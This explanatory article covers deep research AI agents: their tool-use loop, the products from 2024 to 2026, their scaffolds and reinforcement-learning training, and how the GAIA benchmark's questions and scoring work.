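# Deep research agents and how they are evaluated, with the GAIA and xbench-DeepSearch benchmarks

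## What a deep research agent is and how the products appeared

A deep research agent is an AI system that takes a question, searches and reads the web by itself for several minutes or longer, and returns a long report with citations. Google released the first product called Deep Research in December 2024. By the summer of 2025, OpenAI, Perplexity, xAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI all had their own versions. People use them to survey competitors, prepare for client meetings, get an overview of an unfamiliar subject, or choose a car.

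The makers of deep research agents, and a growing number of academic groups, compare these systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Two widely quoted benchmarks, GAIA and xbench-DeepSearch, consist of questions with one short answer that a grader can mark right or wrong. Users of the products instead get reports of several thousand words, often on questions with no single right answer. A high benchmark score therefore may not mean that a system is useful for real research, and judging this requires some understanding of how the system gets from the question to the report.

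### From language model to agent

A language model takes in text and writes a continuation of it. By itself, it cannot open a web page. Its knowledge stops where its training data stopped, and it keeps no record of which document a fact came from, so it cannot reliably cite sources.

Developers get around both limits with *tool calls*. The software around the model, its *scaffold*, puts a list of tools into the model's instructions, with each tool's name, purpose and arguments. When a search would help, the model writes a structured request (for example, the tool's name and a query) instead of ordinary prose. The scaffold detects the request, runs the search, adds the results to the text so far and runs the model again on the longer text. The model then writes either another request or the final answer.

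This repetition turns a language model into an agent. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes agents as typically just language models that use tools in a loop, based on feedback from their environment. The programmer Simon Willison says more briefly that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal."

Some programs that combine a model with a search engine are workflows rather than agents. Anthropic uses the word *workflow* for systems in which a programmer has fixed the order of the steps, such as a program that always runs one search, opens the top five results and summarizes them. Such a program is cheap and predictable, and it is enough for many questions. In an agent, the model chooses the next step, which suits problems where nobody can say beforehand how many steps the work will take. Agents cost more to run, and their errors compound because an early mistake stays in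 the text that the model works from later.

The loop ends when the model writes its answer instead of making another tool call, in effect judging that it has enough evidence, or when the scaffold stops the run at a preset limit. *DEEPWEB-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a test built for such agents, allowed 200 tool calls and 30 minutes per task and gave no credit for anything still unanswered at that point. An agent that stops too early misses evidence, while one that runs too long spends money and fills its memory with pages of little value.

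That memory is limited because everything the model reads during a run has to fit into its *context window*, the longest text it can process at once. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or fragments of words; 1,000 tokens make roughly 750 English words. According to Google's product page, *Gemini Deep Research*, one session can take in hundreds of pages. Google's system holds them in a window of one million tokens and uses a retrieval component to look up earlier material.

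The *trace* of a run is its complete record, including each search, each page opened and the final answer. Users of the commercial products see an edited part of it, such as a side panel with the steps taken and the sources used.

### Deep search and deep research

Two kinds of task use this loop, and their names are easy to confuse. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, reduce both to the same small model. An agent receives a question *q*. At each step *t* it has a history *h*ₜ, which consists of the question, the actions taken up to then and everything that came back in response. Given that history, it picks one of three actions:

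- `web_search` submits a query to a search engine and returns the top *k* results, each with a title, a web address and a snippet of text.
- `web_fetch` submits a web address and returns the content of that page.
- `stop` ends the run.

A *deep search* agent looks for one specific fact that no single query brings up, such as the year a bridge's engineer took out a first patent, when the page about the bridge does not name the engineer. It returns an answer *ŷ* and the evidence that supports it. A *deep research* agent returns a report *r* = *f*(*q*, *D*), where *D* is the pool of documents it has gathered and *f* is the language model that writes the report from them.

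Deep search and deep research involve the same actions and differ only in what the agent produces, so different parts of the task are hard. In deep search, the hard part is finding the fact, and the answer is then a few words long. In deep research, the individual facts may be easy to find, but the agent also has to reconcile sources that disagree, organize the material and draw conclusions that follow from it.

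The two also need different grading. Anyone with the stored answer can mark a deep search result right or wrong. Yu and colleagues propose that a report must have three qualities: grounding in the gathered documents, *G*(*r*, *D*); consistency across sources, *C*(*r*, *D*); and completeness with respect to the question, *U*(*r*, *q*). None of these measures whether the report's claims are true, so an agent that collected only poor sources and summarized them faithfully would do well on grounding and still mislead its reader. The same paper points out that a right answer can also mislead, because the agent may have reached it through invalid reasoning.

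Usage outside this paper is looser. Xie and colleagues place web tasks on a scale that runs from single searches through deep search to deep research, where the agent has to combine numbers from many documents into a figure that no page states. Their example is a financial analyst who compares chip vendors using regulatory filings, trade press and earnings calls, then works through several layers of arithmetic and assumptions. By that definition, the output can be a table of numbers with no report. Product names don't reliably show which kind of task a tool does. xAI sold a report-writing agent as DeepSearch, and ChatGPT's ordinary search function, which returns a short summary with links, is neither deep search nor deep research.

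Commercial products also do more than the three actions allow. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing deep research* (2025), describes an agent that can also read files the user uploads and run Python code for analysis and charts. Google's agent can read Gmail, Drive and Chat with the user's permission. Google describes the writing as several passes of self-critique, whereas the formal model represents it as a single function.

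### One request, from question to report

The uses OpenAI suggested at launch included a personalized report on the best commuter bike. Suppose someone with a hilly eight-mile route and $1,500 to spend asks for one.

Before searching the web, ChatGPT may ask clarifying questions, such as whether an electric bike would do and whether there is indoor parking at work. It then proposes a research plan, which the user can edit. The user can also limit the search to named websites, or prioritize those sites while leaving the rest of the web open. OpenAI's current help page, *Deep research in ChatGPT*, describes these steps. They exist because a vague request could otherwise send the agent in a useless direction for many minutes.

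The agent then begins its loop by searching for commuter bikes under $1,500 that suit hills, and gets back a list of titles, addresses and snippets. One snippet names a top pick but leaves out its weight and gears, so the agent fetches the page. The review is a year old, and a second search turns up a higher current price. Because the manufacturer's page gives a different weight from the reviewer's, the agent looks for an independent measurement. It then searches for owners' complaints, finds a forum thread about a brake recall, and opens the safety regulator's notice to check it. Each step depends on the results of the previous one, so no programmer could have written the sequence in advance.

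The agent stops when new searches add little. It then writes a recommendation, perhaps with a comparison table, and puts links to its sources next to the claims. In ChatGPT, the result opens in a full-screen view with a table of contents, a list of sources and a history of the research. The user can download it as a Word or PDF file. To check the bike's weight, the user follows the link and looks for the number on the manufacturer's page. This takes a minute for one figure and much longer for the whole report.

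In Platformer's *ChatGPT's deep research might be the first good agent*, a technology journalist asked ChatGPT how publishers could benefit from the Fediverse, a network of social media services that exchange posts through shared protocols. ChatGPT first asked four clarifying questions, including whether the journalist meant a long-established or an online-only publisher and how technical the analysis should be. Five minutes after the journalist answered, it had finished a 4,955-word report, which would take an average adult about twenty minutes to read.

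### Browsing models before the products

OpenAI had built most of this loop by 2021. Its WebGPT was a version of the GPT-3 language model trained to answer questions using a text-only browser. The model could run a search, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase on a page, save a quotation or end the browsing. It then wrote an answer of about a paragraph, with references to the saved quotations. WebGPT remained a research project, and ChatGPT had no access to the web when it opened to the public in November 2022.

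ChatGPT gained access to outside services in March 2023 through plugins. OpenAI made one for browsing the web and one for running code, and other companies made plugins for tasks such as booking travel. Users could now ask about recent events and get answers with links. This was still a chat, in which the model looked something up to write its next reply.

AutoGPT went further in the same month. Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, released it on March 30, 2023 as free software built on OpenAI's GPT-4 model. The user gave an agent a name, a role and up to five goals. The program had GPT-4 break the goals into smaller tasks and work through them using web browsing and file storage, without waiting for further commands. It became the top trending project on the code-sharing site GitHub. People used it to do market research and compare headphones, the kinds of requests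 that deep research products now serve.

AutoGPT did not work well. It got stuck in loops, repeated tasks it had already done, and built later steps on its own earlier mistakes. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, blamed the model's limited context window. AutoGPT was also expensive to run, because GPT-4 cost about three cents per 1,000 tokens read and an agent has to reread its history at every step. With GPT-4's standard window of about 8,000 tokens full, input alone cost about 24 cents per step, or $12 for fifty steps. A reviewer for Tom's Hardware said the program might be too autonomous to be useful, because it asked no clarifying questions and gave the user no chance to correct its course.

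The later products addressed each of these complaints. They show the user a plan or ask questions before starting. Their context windows are far larger, and the million-token window Google offered at the end of 2024 was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-4's original one. Their makers also trained models specifically for long browsing tasks, whereas AutoGPT relied on instructions to a general chat model.

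### The launches of 2024 and 2025

*Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini* (Citron, 2024) announced Google's Deep Research feature on December 11, 2024, in English only, for paying subscribers to the Gemini assistant. The user enters a question and receives a research plan to revise or approve. Over a few minutes, the system then searches, reads, and starts new searches based on what it has learned. The report links to the original sources, and the user can export it to Google Docs. Google claims to have pioneered the category. This search loop was older, as WebGPT and AutoGPT show, but Google seems to have been the first large company to package it as a finished consumer product with a plan at the start and a cited report at the end.

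OpenAI followed on February 2, 2025 with a product of almost the same name. Its runs took longer, 5 to 30 minutes, and the user could leave and wait for a notification. It used a version of o3 that OpenAI had trained for browsing and data analysis. Reasoning models like o3 work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI promised reports at the level of a research analyst, finished in tens of minutes instead of the many hours a person would need. Its evidence included an internal evaluation in which experts judged that the system had automated hours of difficult investigation, but outsiders could not check this. OpenAI acknowledged that the system sometimes made up facts, had trouble telling authoritative information from rumor, and often failed to convey how uncertain a finding was. The last two weaknesses matter as much as the first to someone relying on a report, because a link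 to a real page does not protect against them.

OpenAI limited early access because of the cost of computation. It began with subscribers to its $200-a-month Pro plan, who got up to 100 queries a month, and opened the feature to the cheaper Plus plan on February 25. In April it added a lighter version based on the smaller o4-mini model, which raised the monthly allowance to 25 queries for Plus and 250 for Pro and gave free users five.

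Perplexity, whose main product is a search engine that answers in prose with citations, released its own Deep Research on February 14, 2025. People without a subscription could run up to five queries a day and paying users 500, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has its own ‘Deep Research’ tool now too* (2025). Willison (2025) noted that this was the third product with "Deep Research" in its name and that all three did effectively the same thing. They gathered information from many websites and used models with long context windows to turn it into a report.

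xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, joined within days. Its Grok 3 models came out on February 17, by the timeline in United Nations University's *Deep research revolutionizing information synthesis with AI*, and with them came DeepSearch. As Axios' *Elon Musk unveils Grok 3 chatbot* (2025) relates, the company pitched it partly as a novel sort of search engine and partly as a first step toward agents. *Grok 3 Scales Up*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, groups it with Google's and OpenAI's agents because it too searched the web and compiled detailed reports.

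Anthropic released Research for its Claude assistant on April 15, 2025, as an early beta for its higher-priced plans in the United States, Japan and Brazil. Anthropic's *Claude takes research to new places* (2025) describes Claude running multiple searches that build on each other and deciding what to investigate next. The larger novelty was that Claude could search a customer's email, calendar and documents in Google Workspace along with the web. A sales team, for instance, could get a briefing that drew on its own correspondence with a client.

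Two companies with Chinese founders released products in the same period. The startup behind Manus introduced it in March 2025 as a general agent that worked on a virtual computer in the cloud. It could produce research reports as well as websites and spreadsheets. In June, Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi chatbot, released Kimi-Researcher, a narrower agent that took a question, searched at length and wrote a report.

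### What the products run on in late 2026

The names have stayed the same while the models underneath have changed several times. For the two largest products the succession looks like this:

| | Gemini Deep Research | ChatGPT deep research |
|---|---|---|
| At launch | Gemini 1.5 Pro (December 2024) | a version of o3 trained for browsing (February 2025) |
| During 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking; Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental from April; Gemini 3 Pro in the developers' version from December | o4-mini added for a lighter version in April |
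| During 2026 | Gemini 3 on the product page | a GPT-5.2 model from February; now "the latest models" |

The April 2025 change is in the release notes from Google (2025), and *Google rolls out enhanced Gemini deep research* (2025) covers the December version, which let outside developers build the research agent into their own software. The last row is somewhat uncertain. OpenAI does not name the current model and lets users pick an older one. According to the company's release list, GPT-6 began rolling out across ChatGPT on October 7, 2026, so a deep research run at the end of the year most likely uses a model of that generation. At Google, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* on October 13 that the company's newest model was open to consumers, and Deep Research may have moved to it since.

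Meanwhile, deep research has become harder to distinguish from ordinary chat and from general agents. In May 2025 Anthropic built what it called light Research into Claude's normal web search, which then began adjusting the depth of a search to the question (Willison, 2025). Users no longer had to choose a research mode to get several rounds of searching. That July, OpenAI offered deeper research with a visual browser inside ChatGPT agent, its general agent for carrying out tasks online.

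Coding agents can also do deep research. These are programs such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which developers run to write and test software. They already have the loop, the tools and the capacity for long runs, so they need only a search tool to do research on the web. Xie and colleagues, writing in May 2026, describe two tracks of deep research, commercial products and coding agents, and report that practitioners increasingly pair coding agents with the strongest models for open-web research. To test nine models at deep research, they ran eight in Claude Code and one in Codex, with the built-in search switched off and the same three browsing tools for all.

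OpenAI has since combined the two tracks by letting a general agent do deep research on request. On September 9, 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, deep research became available in Codex and in ChatGPT Work, the part of ChatGPT that handles longer office tasks. A user types @Deep Research or asks for it. The result can be an editable document, a presentation, a spreadsheet or a website, and each run counts toward the user's general allowance for Work and Codex. By then, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, Plus subscribers could use GPT-6 Astra in both products.

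Yet deep research remains a separate feature in the chat window, with its own menu entry and its own usage limits, which the September change did not change. OpenAI still advises people to use search for quick facts and deep research for depth. General models and coding agents have adopted the loop of searching and reading more thoroughly than the rest of the product. Beyond that loop, the product still mostly adds a plan to approve, control over the sources, a report view with a list of references, and a budget large enough for a long run.

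In a table of benchmark scores, "OpenAI deep research" may refer to the o3 system of February 2025, the lighter o4-mini version or a 2026 model. A score listed under a general model's name may also come from a scaffold that does the same work as a deep research agent. Readers therefore need the date, the model and a description of the tools to identify the system that was tested.

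## How the systems are built and trained

Developers build deep research agents in two main ways. In a single-loop design, one model does all the searching, reading and writing in one continuous run. In a multi-agent design, the scaffold runs several copies of a model, gives each copy part of the work and combines the results. Both designs need a model that searches well, and developers train models to do this on large sets of practice questions. These questions often closely resemble the benchmark questions, which affects how benchmark scores should be interpreted.

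### One model in a long loop

A single-loop agent works like the one in the commuter-bike example and writes its report from whatever is in its context window at the end. Researchers call this pattern ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. Its advantage is that the model writing the report has read the sources themselves, not another model's summary of them.

Its weakness is that the context window fills up during the run. At 5,000 tokens per web page, about 25 pages would fill a window of 128,000 tokens. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes three resulting problems. First, evidence, notes and draft text share the same limited space, and a scaffold that compresses older material may drop a detail that matters later. Second, early findings shape the model's developing account and so narrow its later searches. Third, a model that revises by rewriting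 its whole report regenerates many passages that the new evidence does not affect.

Developers have several ways to save space. Some scaffolds replace old steps with a short summary, or store findings in files that the model can reopen. Others have a second model condense each page before the main one reads it. DR Tulu 2, an agent from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), instead uses a text terminal, according to Goodtech's *DR Tulu 2*. Its commands include `grep`, which prints only the lines that contain a given word. All of these methods can lose information. For example, an agent that searches a bike review for "weight" will miss a line that says only "28 lb."

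A plan helps an agent stick to the user's question during a long run. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of the field, defines planning as turning the question into a structured set of subgoals or actions. The agent in *DeepPlanner* (2025) must write a plan in its first turn and then follow it, though it may change the plan as evidence comes in. Without a plan, the model lost track of conditions in the question and drifted to unrelated people or things.

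### Several agents with a shared plan

LongCat-DeepResearch is a multi-agent system that the Chinese delivery company Meituan published in September 2026. One recorded run shows how its stages fit together. The task was to review methods of managing investment portfolios, from classical theory to machine learning, in work published up to April 2024.

Three planning agents work separately, and each searches and reads a little before proposing a plan, so that the plan reflects real sources and not only the model's memory. A Planning Judge merges the three plans, a Critic looks for gaps, and a Reviser fills them. The resulting document, called ResearchSpec, lists each section's scope, the questions to answer, the people or cases to cover, and some leads to sources. The portfolio plan had 19 sections. The Critic found that it left out a 2017 paper, "Deep Portfolio Theory," and the Reviser added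 a question about the paper to an existing section.

After software checks that the plan is well formed, the scaffold gives each research agent the user's question, the whole plan and one section to write. Each agent works in its own context window, in parallel with other agents, and produces a finished section with citations. As in a single loop, the agent that found the evidence also writes it up, but no research agent has to hold the material for all 19 sections.

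Agents tend to repeat each other when they cannot see each other's drafts. In the portfolio report, two sections described Fama and French's 1992 finding that beta, a measure of how strongly a stock moves with the market, did not explain average returns. LongCat's scaffold first joins the sections unchanged. A Global Editor then reads the whole draft, decides where repeated material belongs and lists the changes, and Local Editors each revise one part. The Global Editor assigned the finding to the section on the model that Fama and French proposed instead, and a Local Editor shortened the other account and added a cross-reference. The cross-reference pointed to "S1.5," but the section's heading in the finished report lacks that label.

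LongCat does not change the plan once the research starts. Research agents can follow new leads within their own sections, but anything missing from the plan tends to be missing from the report. The portfolio report scored 89.29 out of 100 even though it missed a few required items. A report on generative AI and the labor market scored 11.43. It was 121,366 characters long, roughly 20,000 words, but both the plan and the report left out two studies that the grading *rubric*, a list of separate criteria, required.

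### What each part of LongCat adds

Zhu and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove or simplify one part of a system to see how much the score drops. They used subsets of DeepResearch Bench II and ResearchRubrics, two benchmarks that grade whole reports.

| Version of LongCat | DeepResearch Bench II | ResearchRubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 48.68 | 79.14 |
| One planner and a Reviser, without Judge or Critic | 44.65 | 74.46 |
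| One agent researches and drafts the whole report | 45.64 | 78.49 |
| No editors | 48.60 | 78.00 |

Simplifying the planning lowered scores the most, by 4 to 5 points on each benchmark. Giving all the research to one agent lowered the score by 3 points on DeepResearch Bench II and by less than 1 on ResearchRubrics. Removing the editors made almost no difference on DeepResearch Bench II and lowered the ResearchRubrics score by about 1 point.

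More planning did not keep helping. In a separate experiment on ResearchRubrics tasks, the team saved the plan at four stages, produced a report from each version, and counted how many of the rubric's positive criteria each version of the plan already covered.

| Plan used | Criteria covered by the plan | Score of the finished report |
|---|---|---|
| One planner's plan | 53.76% | 81.67 |
| Three plans merged | 60.47% | 85.13 |
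| Merged plan after one round of critique | 63.14% | 84.34 |
| Merged plan after two rounds | 62.48% | 84.89 |

Merging three plans improved both the plan and the report, but a round of critique then improved only the plan. The score for implicit requirements, things a user would expect without asking, fell from 87.11 to 82.76 after one round and rose to 87.99 after two. Some of that change is probably noise, because each report received only one grade. The team had also seen these subsets before and had chosen some of them using earlier scores.

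Editing also had mixed effects. Three rounds with an improved editor, which could consult excerpts from the sources, raised the DeepResearch Bench II score by 2.51 points and the ResearchRubrics score by 0.09. In one report, on a way of shaping metal, most of the facts that earned points after editing were already in the unedited draft, but the *LLM judge*, a language model that grades another system's output, had not credited them.

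Replacing the single loop with the multi-agent scaffold had a larger effect than any individual part. With an older LongCat model, it raised the average score over three benchmarks from 47.04 to 58.05. Switching to the newer model raised the average to 62.14. Zhu and colleagues did not equalize the computation each version used, so part of the scaffold's 11-point gain may come from more searching and writing.

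They also compared the complete system with three commercial products, which ran on Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

| Benchmark | Gemini | ChatGPT | Claude | LongCat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | 50.21 | 54.95 | 53.43 | 55.25 |
| DeepResearch Bench II | 46.72 | 47.16 | 48.18 | 51.35 |
| ResearchRubrics | 64.92 | 74.21 | 72.91 | 79.83 |
| Meituan's own benchmark | 42.49 | 76.59 | 61.42 | 76.04 |

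LongCat's lead of 0.30 points on DeepResearch Bench, where 50 means as good as a stored reference report, is too small to matter, and two systems on that benchmark's public leaderboard scored higher. Its leads on the other two public benchmarks are clearer, but the team averaged only the reports that received grades, and the number of graded reports differed between systems. LongCat's weak point was readability, on which it scored below ChatGPT and Claude on DeepResearch Bench, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that its reports can be long, dense or repetitive.

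### Training on questions with known answers

Scaffolds only organize what the model can already do. To make the model itself better at searching, developers use *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a practice question several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behavior in the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

Developers usually write deep search questions backward, starting with the answer and the pages that lead to it. They leave names out of the question so that the agent has to search for the answer. For the question about the bridge engineer's first patent, they might describe the bridge only by its river and its unusual arch.

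Hussain, Wu and Lu (2026), in *DecomposeR*, write such an attempt as a sequence:

τ = (*x*, *m*₁, *o*₁, …, *m*_T, *o*_T, *y*)

Here *x* is the question, each *m* is something the model wrote, such as a search query, each *o* is the result it got back, and *y* is the final answer. The reward *R*(*x*, *y*) depends only on the question and the final answer. In the simplest case it is 1 if *y* matches the stored answer and 0 if not. Because the same answer can take different forms ("1871" or "in the year 1871"), developers may use an LLM judge to compare *y* with a list of accepted answers.

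A common training method, GRPO, compares attempts at the same question with each other. Attempt *i* gets the value

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean of *R*) / (standard deviation of *R*)

If one of four attempts is right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the right attempt gets a normalized reward of +1.5 and each wrong one gets −0.5. Training then makes the steps of the right attempt more likely and those of the others less likely. If all four are right or all four are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them. Useful practice questions are therefore ones that the model gets right only some of the time.

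This method also gives every step in an attempt the same credit. If an agent runs nine good searches and then misreads the last page, all ten steps count as bad. Hussain and colleagues address this by training a planner and an answer writer separately. The planner is rewarded for covering the topic, varying its queries and connecting the evidence, and the writer has its own reward. Their system scored 5.1 to 8.0 points higher than comparable open systems on benchmarks with long answers.

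Reports are harder to reward than short answers because they can't be checked against a stored answer. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (Mei, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a rubric for each question. A judge model marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the share met, so a report that meets seven of ten criteria gets 0.7. The judge has to assess every criterion for every attempt, and someone has to write the criteria. Experts are expensive, and Mei and colleagues argue that a language model writing criteria from memory tends to produce generic ones about clarity and coherence. They instead have an agent research each question first and base the rubric on what it finds.

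Short answers take much less work to grade, since each attempt needs only one comparison, and a well-organized report can't earn the reward despite a wrong fact. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) write in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics for Deep Research* that most open deep research agents train on easily checked short-answer questions, and that this approach does not extend to realistic long reports. They used rubrics that change during training to develop the first DR Tulu, a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, whose count is a rough measure of its size). Commercial developers also go beyond short answers. Zhu and colleagues note that OpenAI's training for its 2025 product included open-ended tasks graded with rubrics.

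### DR Tulu 2 and its simulated web

Searching the live web during training is slow and expensive. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* estimates that one attempt at a question often takes more than 100 searches and a full training run about 10 million. Search fees for the first DR Tulu were about $5,000 per run. Search companies also limit how many requests a customer can send, and beyond some point adding more processors doesn't speed up training.

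For DR Tulu 2, released on December 1, 2026, Ai2 replaced the live web with a stored copy of the pages an agent would be likely to need. Chen, Faria and colleagues call their method DR-Anything in *DR Tulu 2*. It begins with a collection of documents, such as financial filings, and as few as 100 seeds, which can be names, facts or user queries. A research agent explores the collection from each seed, then writes a question and a *verifier*, the check used to score attempts. The software then simulates the queries an agent would be likely to issue, runs them once on the real web, and saves the pages. According to Goodtech, the local search index also includes distractor pages to make it more like the real web.

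Chen and colleagues built three such environments, for general web search, financial filings and scientific literature, and compared training in them with training on the live web. Search fees fell from $4,548 to $17.52, and the average time spent waiting for search results per attempt fell from 186 seconds to 0.8 seconds. These figures exclude the cost of the processors that run the model.

The agents then had to search the live web. An untrained model scored 27.5, one trained on the live web scored 35.4, and one trained in simulation scored 38.2. Training in simulation therefore did not reduce accuracy, which had been a concern because earlier agents trained on fixed collections such as Wikipedia had often done worse than agents trained on live search. With the same questions, adding the pages gathered by DR-Anything gave better results than a fixed collection did.

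Chen and colleagues also found that training with a weaker *retriever*, the component that returns the documents it ranks as most relevant to a query, produced an agent that searched more persistently and did better on the live web than one trained with a stronger retriever. A likely reason is that the agent could not rely on its first query to bring up the right page.

Cheap searches also made longer training attempts possible. DR Tulu 2 could make up to 150 tool calls per attempt and had a context window of 128,000 tokens. Earlier open agents had trained with 16,000 to 64,000 tokens and in some cases only 10 calls.

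DR Tulu 2 has 4 billion parameters and averaged 49.3 over ten benchmarks. Its base model averaged 30.8 before the training, according to Le Fil IA's *DR Tulu 2* (2026), an AI-written summary of Ai2's announcement. The strongest earlier open agent, Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch, averaged 39.6. DR Tulu 2 scored 44.6% on BrowseComp, whose questions require hard-to-find facts, 57.8% on the financial test FinSearchComp and 39.0% on FrontierScience-Research. It led the open agents on nine of the ten benchmarks and scored 53.1 on the other, BrowseComp-Plus, where the top open agent scored 53.6. It came within 0.9 points of Qwen3.5-397B, a general model nearly a hundred times its size.

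### Practice questions that resemble the test

Training questions and benchmark questions often have the same form. Chen and colleagues observe that existing methods for making practice tasks for local search focus largely on questions about particular people, places or things, with short answers that a program can check. BrowseComp questions have this form too, and those in GAIA and xbench-DeepSearch also have one short answer. DR Tulu 2's training is more varied, but its three environments cover the web, finance and science, as do the ten benchmarks Ai2 used to test it.

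Training for graded reports overlaps with evaluation in a similar way. Zhu and colleagues pair LongCat's training questions with rubrics that, following ResearchRubrics, can include implicit requirements and things a report must not do. They then test LongCat on ResearchRubrics itself. When they put the newer model into the same scaffold, the score rose by 7.93 points on ResearchRubrics, compared with 1.67 on DeepResearch Bench and 2.67 on DeepResearch Bench II. The larger gain on ResearchRubrics may reflect training on similar rubrics, but the newer model also differed in other ways, and the team did not test the effect of the training data separately.

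Resemblance of this kind is different from *contamination*, in which a system has access to the benchmark's questions or answers. Training on similar questions can teach an agent to check every condition in a question, to keep searching after a failed query, and to finish with one short answer in the expected format, but it cannot supply the answer to a new question. Some of what the agent learns is also useful more widely. When Chen and colleagues added training in science and finance, scores also rose on benchmarks outside those fields.

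Training on short-answer questions does little to teach an agent other research skills, such as weighing conflicting sources or conveying how uncertain a finding is. The reward is the same whether the agent found the fact in a regulator's notice or an anonymous forum post, and whether its reasoning was sound or lucky. If a wrong answer and "I could not find this" both earn 0, guessing can raise the reward but never lower it.

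The first DR Tulu was trained to write longer answers, using reinforcement learning with rubrics. According to Ai2's *DR Tulu 8B* page, this training raised its scores by 6.4 to 16.0 points on four tests with long answers and by 0.4 to 7.1 points on three tests with short answers. The skills carried over to short answers to some extent, but the gains were mostly larger on long ones.

The same caution applies to DR Tulu 2's near tie with Qwen3.5-397B. Ai2 trained DR Tulu 2, the smaller model, specifically for search tasks like those in the ten benchmarks, while Qwen3.5-397B is a general model. The near tie is good evidence that a small, cheap model can learn to search well, but much weaker evidence that DR Tulu 2 would write as good a report as Qwen3.5-397B on a question unlike those it trained on.

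## GAIA: the questions, the scoring and the first results

GAIA, short for General AI Assistants, is a set of 466 questions that researchers from Meta, the AI company Hugging Face and the AutoGPT project published in November 2023, a year before the first deep research product. The researchers wanted to know whether an assistant could carry out a chain of ordinary steps, such as finding a page, reading a number off it and doing a small calculation, without making a mistake. About three quarters of the questions require the web, which is why developers of deep research agents later adopted the test.

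### Simple for people, laborious for machines

In 2023 most new benchmarks were designed to be harder than earlier ones, usually by testing more specialized knowledge. GPT-4 had already scored 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, where people without specialist training scored 34.5% and experts an estimated 89.8%. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) argued in *GAIA* that this approach had two problems. First, tasks that are difficult for people are not necessarily difficult for language models. Second, fewer people can mark the answers as tasks get harder. A language model can mark them instead, but it has to be stronger than the model it marks and may have biases, such as preferring whichever answer comes first.

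GAIA uses tasks that are simple to understand and tedious to carry out. A person with a web browser can answer nearly all of them, but must get a series of steps exactly right.

Mialon and colleagues compare this to *proof of work*, a method that computer scientists proposed in the early 1990s to discourage junk email and that Bitcoin later adopted. One computer has to spend effort solving a puzzle, and any other computer can check the solution almost instantly. Similarly, a person may need ten minutes to find a GAIA answer that a program can check in a fraction of a second.

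The comparison only partly holds. A proof-of-work puzzle is tied to a particular message or transaction, so its solution can't be reused for another. GAIA's questions are the same for everyone, so a system that has already seen an answer can repeat it without doing the work.

Mialon and colleagues called solving GAIA a potential milestone in AI research and suggested that artificial general intelligence depends on a system being as robust as the average person on questions like GAIA's. In the conference version of the paper, *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2024), they say that any system that can solve GAIA would be an excellent assistant in practice, but that the field still has to agree on what a truly general assistant would be.

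### The questions and the three levels

The questions are in three levels of difficulty, based on the number of steps and tools that a person needed.

| Level | Questions | Typical work | Example | Stored answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | No more than 5 steps, with one tool or none | How many patients enrolled in a 2018 trial on acne and the bacterium *H. pylori*, according to the NIH website | 90 |
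| 2 | 245 | Roughly 5 to 10 steps, combining several tools | Given a photo of a pint of ice cream, how far its butterfat content is from the US federal standard, as Wikipedia gave it in 2020 | +4.6 |
| 3 | 75 | Any number of steps and tools | Which astronaut in a certain group spent the least time in space, and for how many minutes | White; 5876 |

The boundaries between GAIA's levels are loose. The acne question is in Level 1, although its writer recorded eight steps, from searching for the NIH to copying the enrollment figure from a table. Another route to the answer could be shorter, so the level is only a rough guide to the work an AI system has to do.

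According to the question writers' notes, 355 of the 466 questions need web browsing, 154 need coding or calculation, 138 need an understanding of images, audio or video, and 129 need files such as spreadsheets and PDFs to be read. Many questions need several of these abilities, and 32 need no tool beyond the language model itself. One of those 32 is a logic puzzle about a missing piece of a Rubik's cube, which GPT-4 got wrong.

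An agent that searches well can therefore still lose points on GAIA for other reasons. *OWL* (2025), a paper on a multi-agent system of the same name, sorts 52 of that system's errors on GAIA by cause. The system's tools for images, audio and video caused nine of them, and its web tools caused seven. In one of the nine, the system found the painting and the ocean liner's breakfast menu that the question called for, but misjudged the positions of the fruit in the painting and listed the bananas before the pears.

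GAIA's questions also never require more than clicking through a website, so they don't test tasks such as uploading a file, posting a comment or making a booking.

Mialon and colleagues released 166 questions with their answers, called the *validation set*, for developers to use while building their systems. (The copy researchers use now has 165, according to Princeton's *GAIA Benchmark* page.) The other 300 questions form the *test set*. Its questions are public, but its answers are not. Developers get a score by submitting their systems' answers to a public leaderboard. Each test question is worth a third of a percentage point.

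### From a photograph to "White; 5876"

The Level 3 example in the paper begins with NASA's *Astronomy Picture of the Day* for January 21, 2006, which shows two astronauts, one of whom looks much smaller than the other. The task is to find which member of the smaller astronaut's group had spent the least time in space as of August 2023, excluding anyone who never flew, and how many minutes that person spent there. The answer must be a surname, a semicolon and a whole number.

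According to the record reproduced in *OWL*, the question's writer started by searching for the picture and reading its explanation. In that explanation, *Apollo 12*, Nemiroff and Bonnell (2006) write that Charles "Pete" Conrad took the photograph on the Moon in November 1969, while Alan Bean was collecting soil. Conrad is reflected in Bean's helmet, so he is the smaller astronaut.

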